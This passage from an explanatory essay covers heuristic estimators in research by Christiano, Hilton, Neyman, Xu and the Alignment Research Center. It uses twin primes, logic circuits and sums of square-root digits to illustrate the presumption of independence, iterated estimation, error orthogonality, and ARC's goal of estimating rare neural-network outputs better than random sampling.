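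Their main example is the number of twin primes. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we don't know how the primality of x affects that of x + 2, we can treat the two as independent and multiply, which gives N/(ln N)² pairs, or about 5,200 up to a million. The estimate changes once we notice that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Together with smaller corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, this raises the estimate by about 30%, to 6,900. Allowing for the fact that primes are more common among smaller numbers brings it to about 8,250. The actual number is 8,169.

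Christiano and colleagues call the first step the presumption of independence, and it can produce large errors. The same multiplication gives about 5,200 pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one number in each such pair is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. They also give the example of a small logical circuit with three inputs. Treating every step as independent gives an estimate that the circuit outputs 1 about 47% of the time. It actually outputs 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs, or 25%, because two of its steps depend on a common input. This is much like treating two reports from the same source as independent evidence.

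So an estimator should be able to start from independence and change its answer when someone points out a connection. Christiano and colleagues list further requirements:

- The estimate for a sum should be the sum of the estimates for its parts.
- If someone supplies a proof that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate shouldn't be negative.
- Irrelevant arguments shouldn't change the estimate, and neither should repeating arguments or putting them in a different order.

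An estimator that met the last requirement would treat arguments much as a careful person treats observations. But Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all their requirements, and their best attempt for circuits often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately left out one attractive requirement, that a valid argument should never make an estimate worse. Suppose we want to estimate the sum of three numbers, and we know only that each is either 1 or −1. Our estimate is 0. Someone proves that one of the numbers is 1, so we raise the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the sum is −1, and our new estimate is further from it than the old one. Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some. They hope that a strong enough argument can make an estimate stable. For example, once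 an estimator has the argument about twin primes, adding misleading arguments should not change its estimate much, short of a major discovery about primes.

### Adding up digits

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which it is clear what an estimator should do. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any digits are calculated, each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 4.5 for each digit and 90 for all twenty. A proof that the digit for 101 is 5 raises the total estimate to 90.5.

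| Digits that someone has proved | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---|
| none | 90 |
| 101 | 90.5 |
| 101 and 102 | 90 |
| 101 to 110 | 82 |
| all twenty | 78 |

This example lets us compare sending a conclusion with sending an argument. Suppose Alice has worked out the digits for 101 to 110 and Bob those for 111 to 120. Her estimate is 82 and his is 86. If they average these they get 84, although between them they know that the answer is 78. They would get 78 if they instead added their changes, −8 and −4, to the starting estimate of 90. Exchanging likelihood ratios instead of credences works for the same reason.

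Now suppose their work overlaps. Alice has worked out the digits for 101 to 112, which gives an estimate of 81, and Bob has worked out those for 109 to 120, which gives 91. Adding their changes, −9 and +1, to the original estimate of 90 gives 82. This is too high by 4 because both changes include the digits for 109 to 112, which total 22 instead of the expected 18. Alice and Bob can't correct this from the two estimates alone. If they send their proofs to an estimator, it can count each digit once and return 78.

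A speaker can still mislead an estimator by choosing which proofs to send. Four of the twenty digits are 8 or 9. If someone proves only those four, the estimate rises from 90 to 106, even though every proof is correct. Somebody else can fix this by proving the other digits. That is easy with twenty digits, but for most quantities nobody has a complete list of the arguments a speaker might have left out.

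### Errors that an estimator can't predict

Christiano and colleagues argue that a heuristic estimator, like someone waiting for an observation, should be unable to predict its own errors. They state this as two conditions, in which G(Y given Π) is the estimate of a quantity Y based on a set of arguments Π.

Iterated estimation requires that

G(G(Y given Π) given Π′) = G(Y given Π′)

whenever Π′ is part of Π. In the example, an estimator without any proofs should guess that its estimate after seeing the proof for 101 will be 90. The estimate will in fact be 90.5, which anyone could find out by running the program on that proof. But an estimator that hasn't yet considered the proof has no reason to expect a rise.

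The other condition, error orthogonality, requires that

G((Y − G(Y given Π)) × G(X given Π₁) given Π₂) = 0

whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π. Roughly, an estimator's error about one quantity should be unrelated to its estimate of any other, as far as it can tell. Suppose its estimates of Y tended to be 2 too low whenever its estimate of X was 10 above normal, and 2 too high whenever its estimate of X was 10 below normal. It could then remove the error by adding a fifth of X's departure from normal to its estimate of Y. An estimator that breaks the condition is therefore failing to use something it has already worked out.

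These conditions are sensible but hard to use as a test. An estimator could pass iterated estimation with a special rule that detects questions about its own output and returns whatever the condition requires, which would not show how well it handles arguments. Without such a rule, someone has to analyze how a complicated program estimates its own results.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a condition, which they called accuracy, that anyone can check from outside the estimator. The estimator's errors must average zero over a known collection of quantities and be unrelated to certain simple predictors. For the average product of several related random quantities, they found that computing an accurate estimate of a simple form is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, which is generally harder than finding one. Approximate accuracy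 was feasible under some assumptions. They also had difficulties with the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products of its entries. They eventually rejected accuracy as a way to state their principle and left open how to state it correctly.

### Competing with random samples

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their proposal at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use such estimates to understand neural networks. In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's outputs more accurately than one could by running it on random inputs (*Competing with sampling*, 2025).

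Random sampling is a harder benchmark to beat for common events than for rare ones. 10,000 random inputs are usually enough to estimate a probability near 1/2 to within about a percentage point. But distinguishing a probability of 1/2²⁵⁶ from one of 1/2⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ inputs, while reasoning about how the system works might be a quick way to tell them apart. ARC cares about rare events because it wants to estimate how often an AI model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

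ARC's work now centers on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. As *Low probability estimation* summarizes it, whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some algorithm that uses the quantity's structure should be able to do at least as well. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on several kinds of random problem, including estimating the number of solutions to a random logic puzzle and the permanent of a random matrix. ARC has also launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its estimates for simple neural networks with random settings.

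These problems are narrower than combining any set of arguments about any quantity. But we can roughly value an argument by counting the samples needed to reach the same accuracy. An argument that halves the typical error is worth about as much as quadrupling the number of samples, because the error of a random sample shrinks with the square root of its size. We can't simply add up the values of several arguments, since two may rest on the same regularity and replace the same samples. The method also doesn't apply to questions with nothing to sample, such as whether one remote digit of pi is even.
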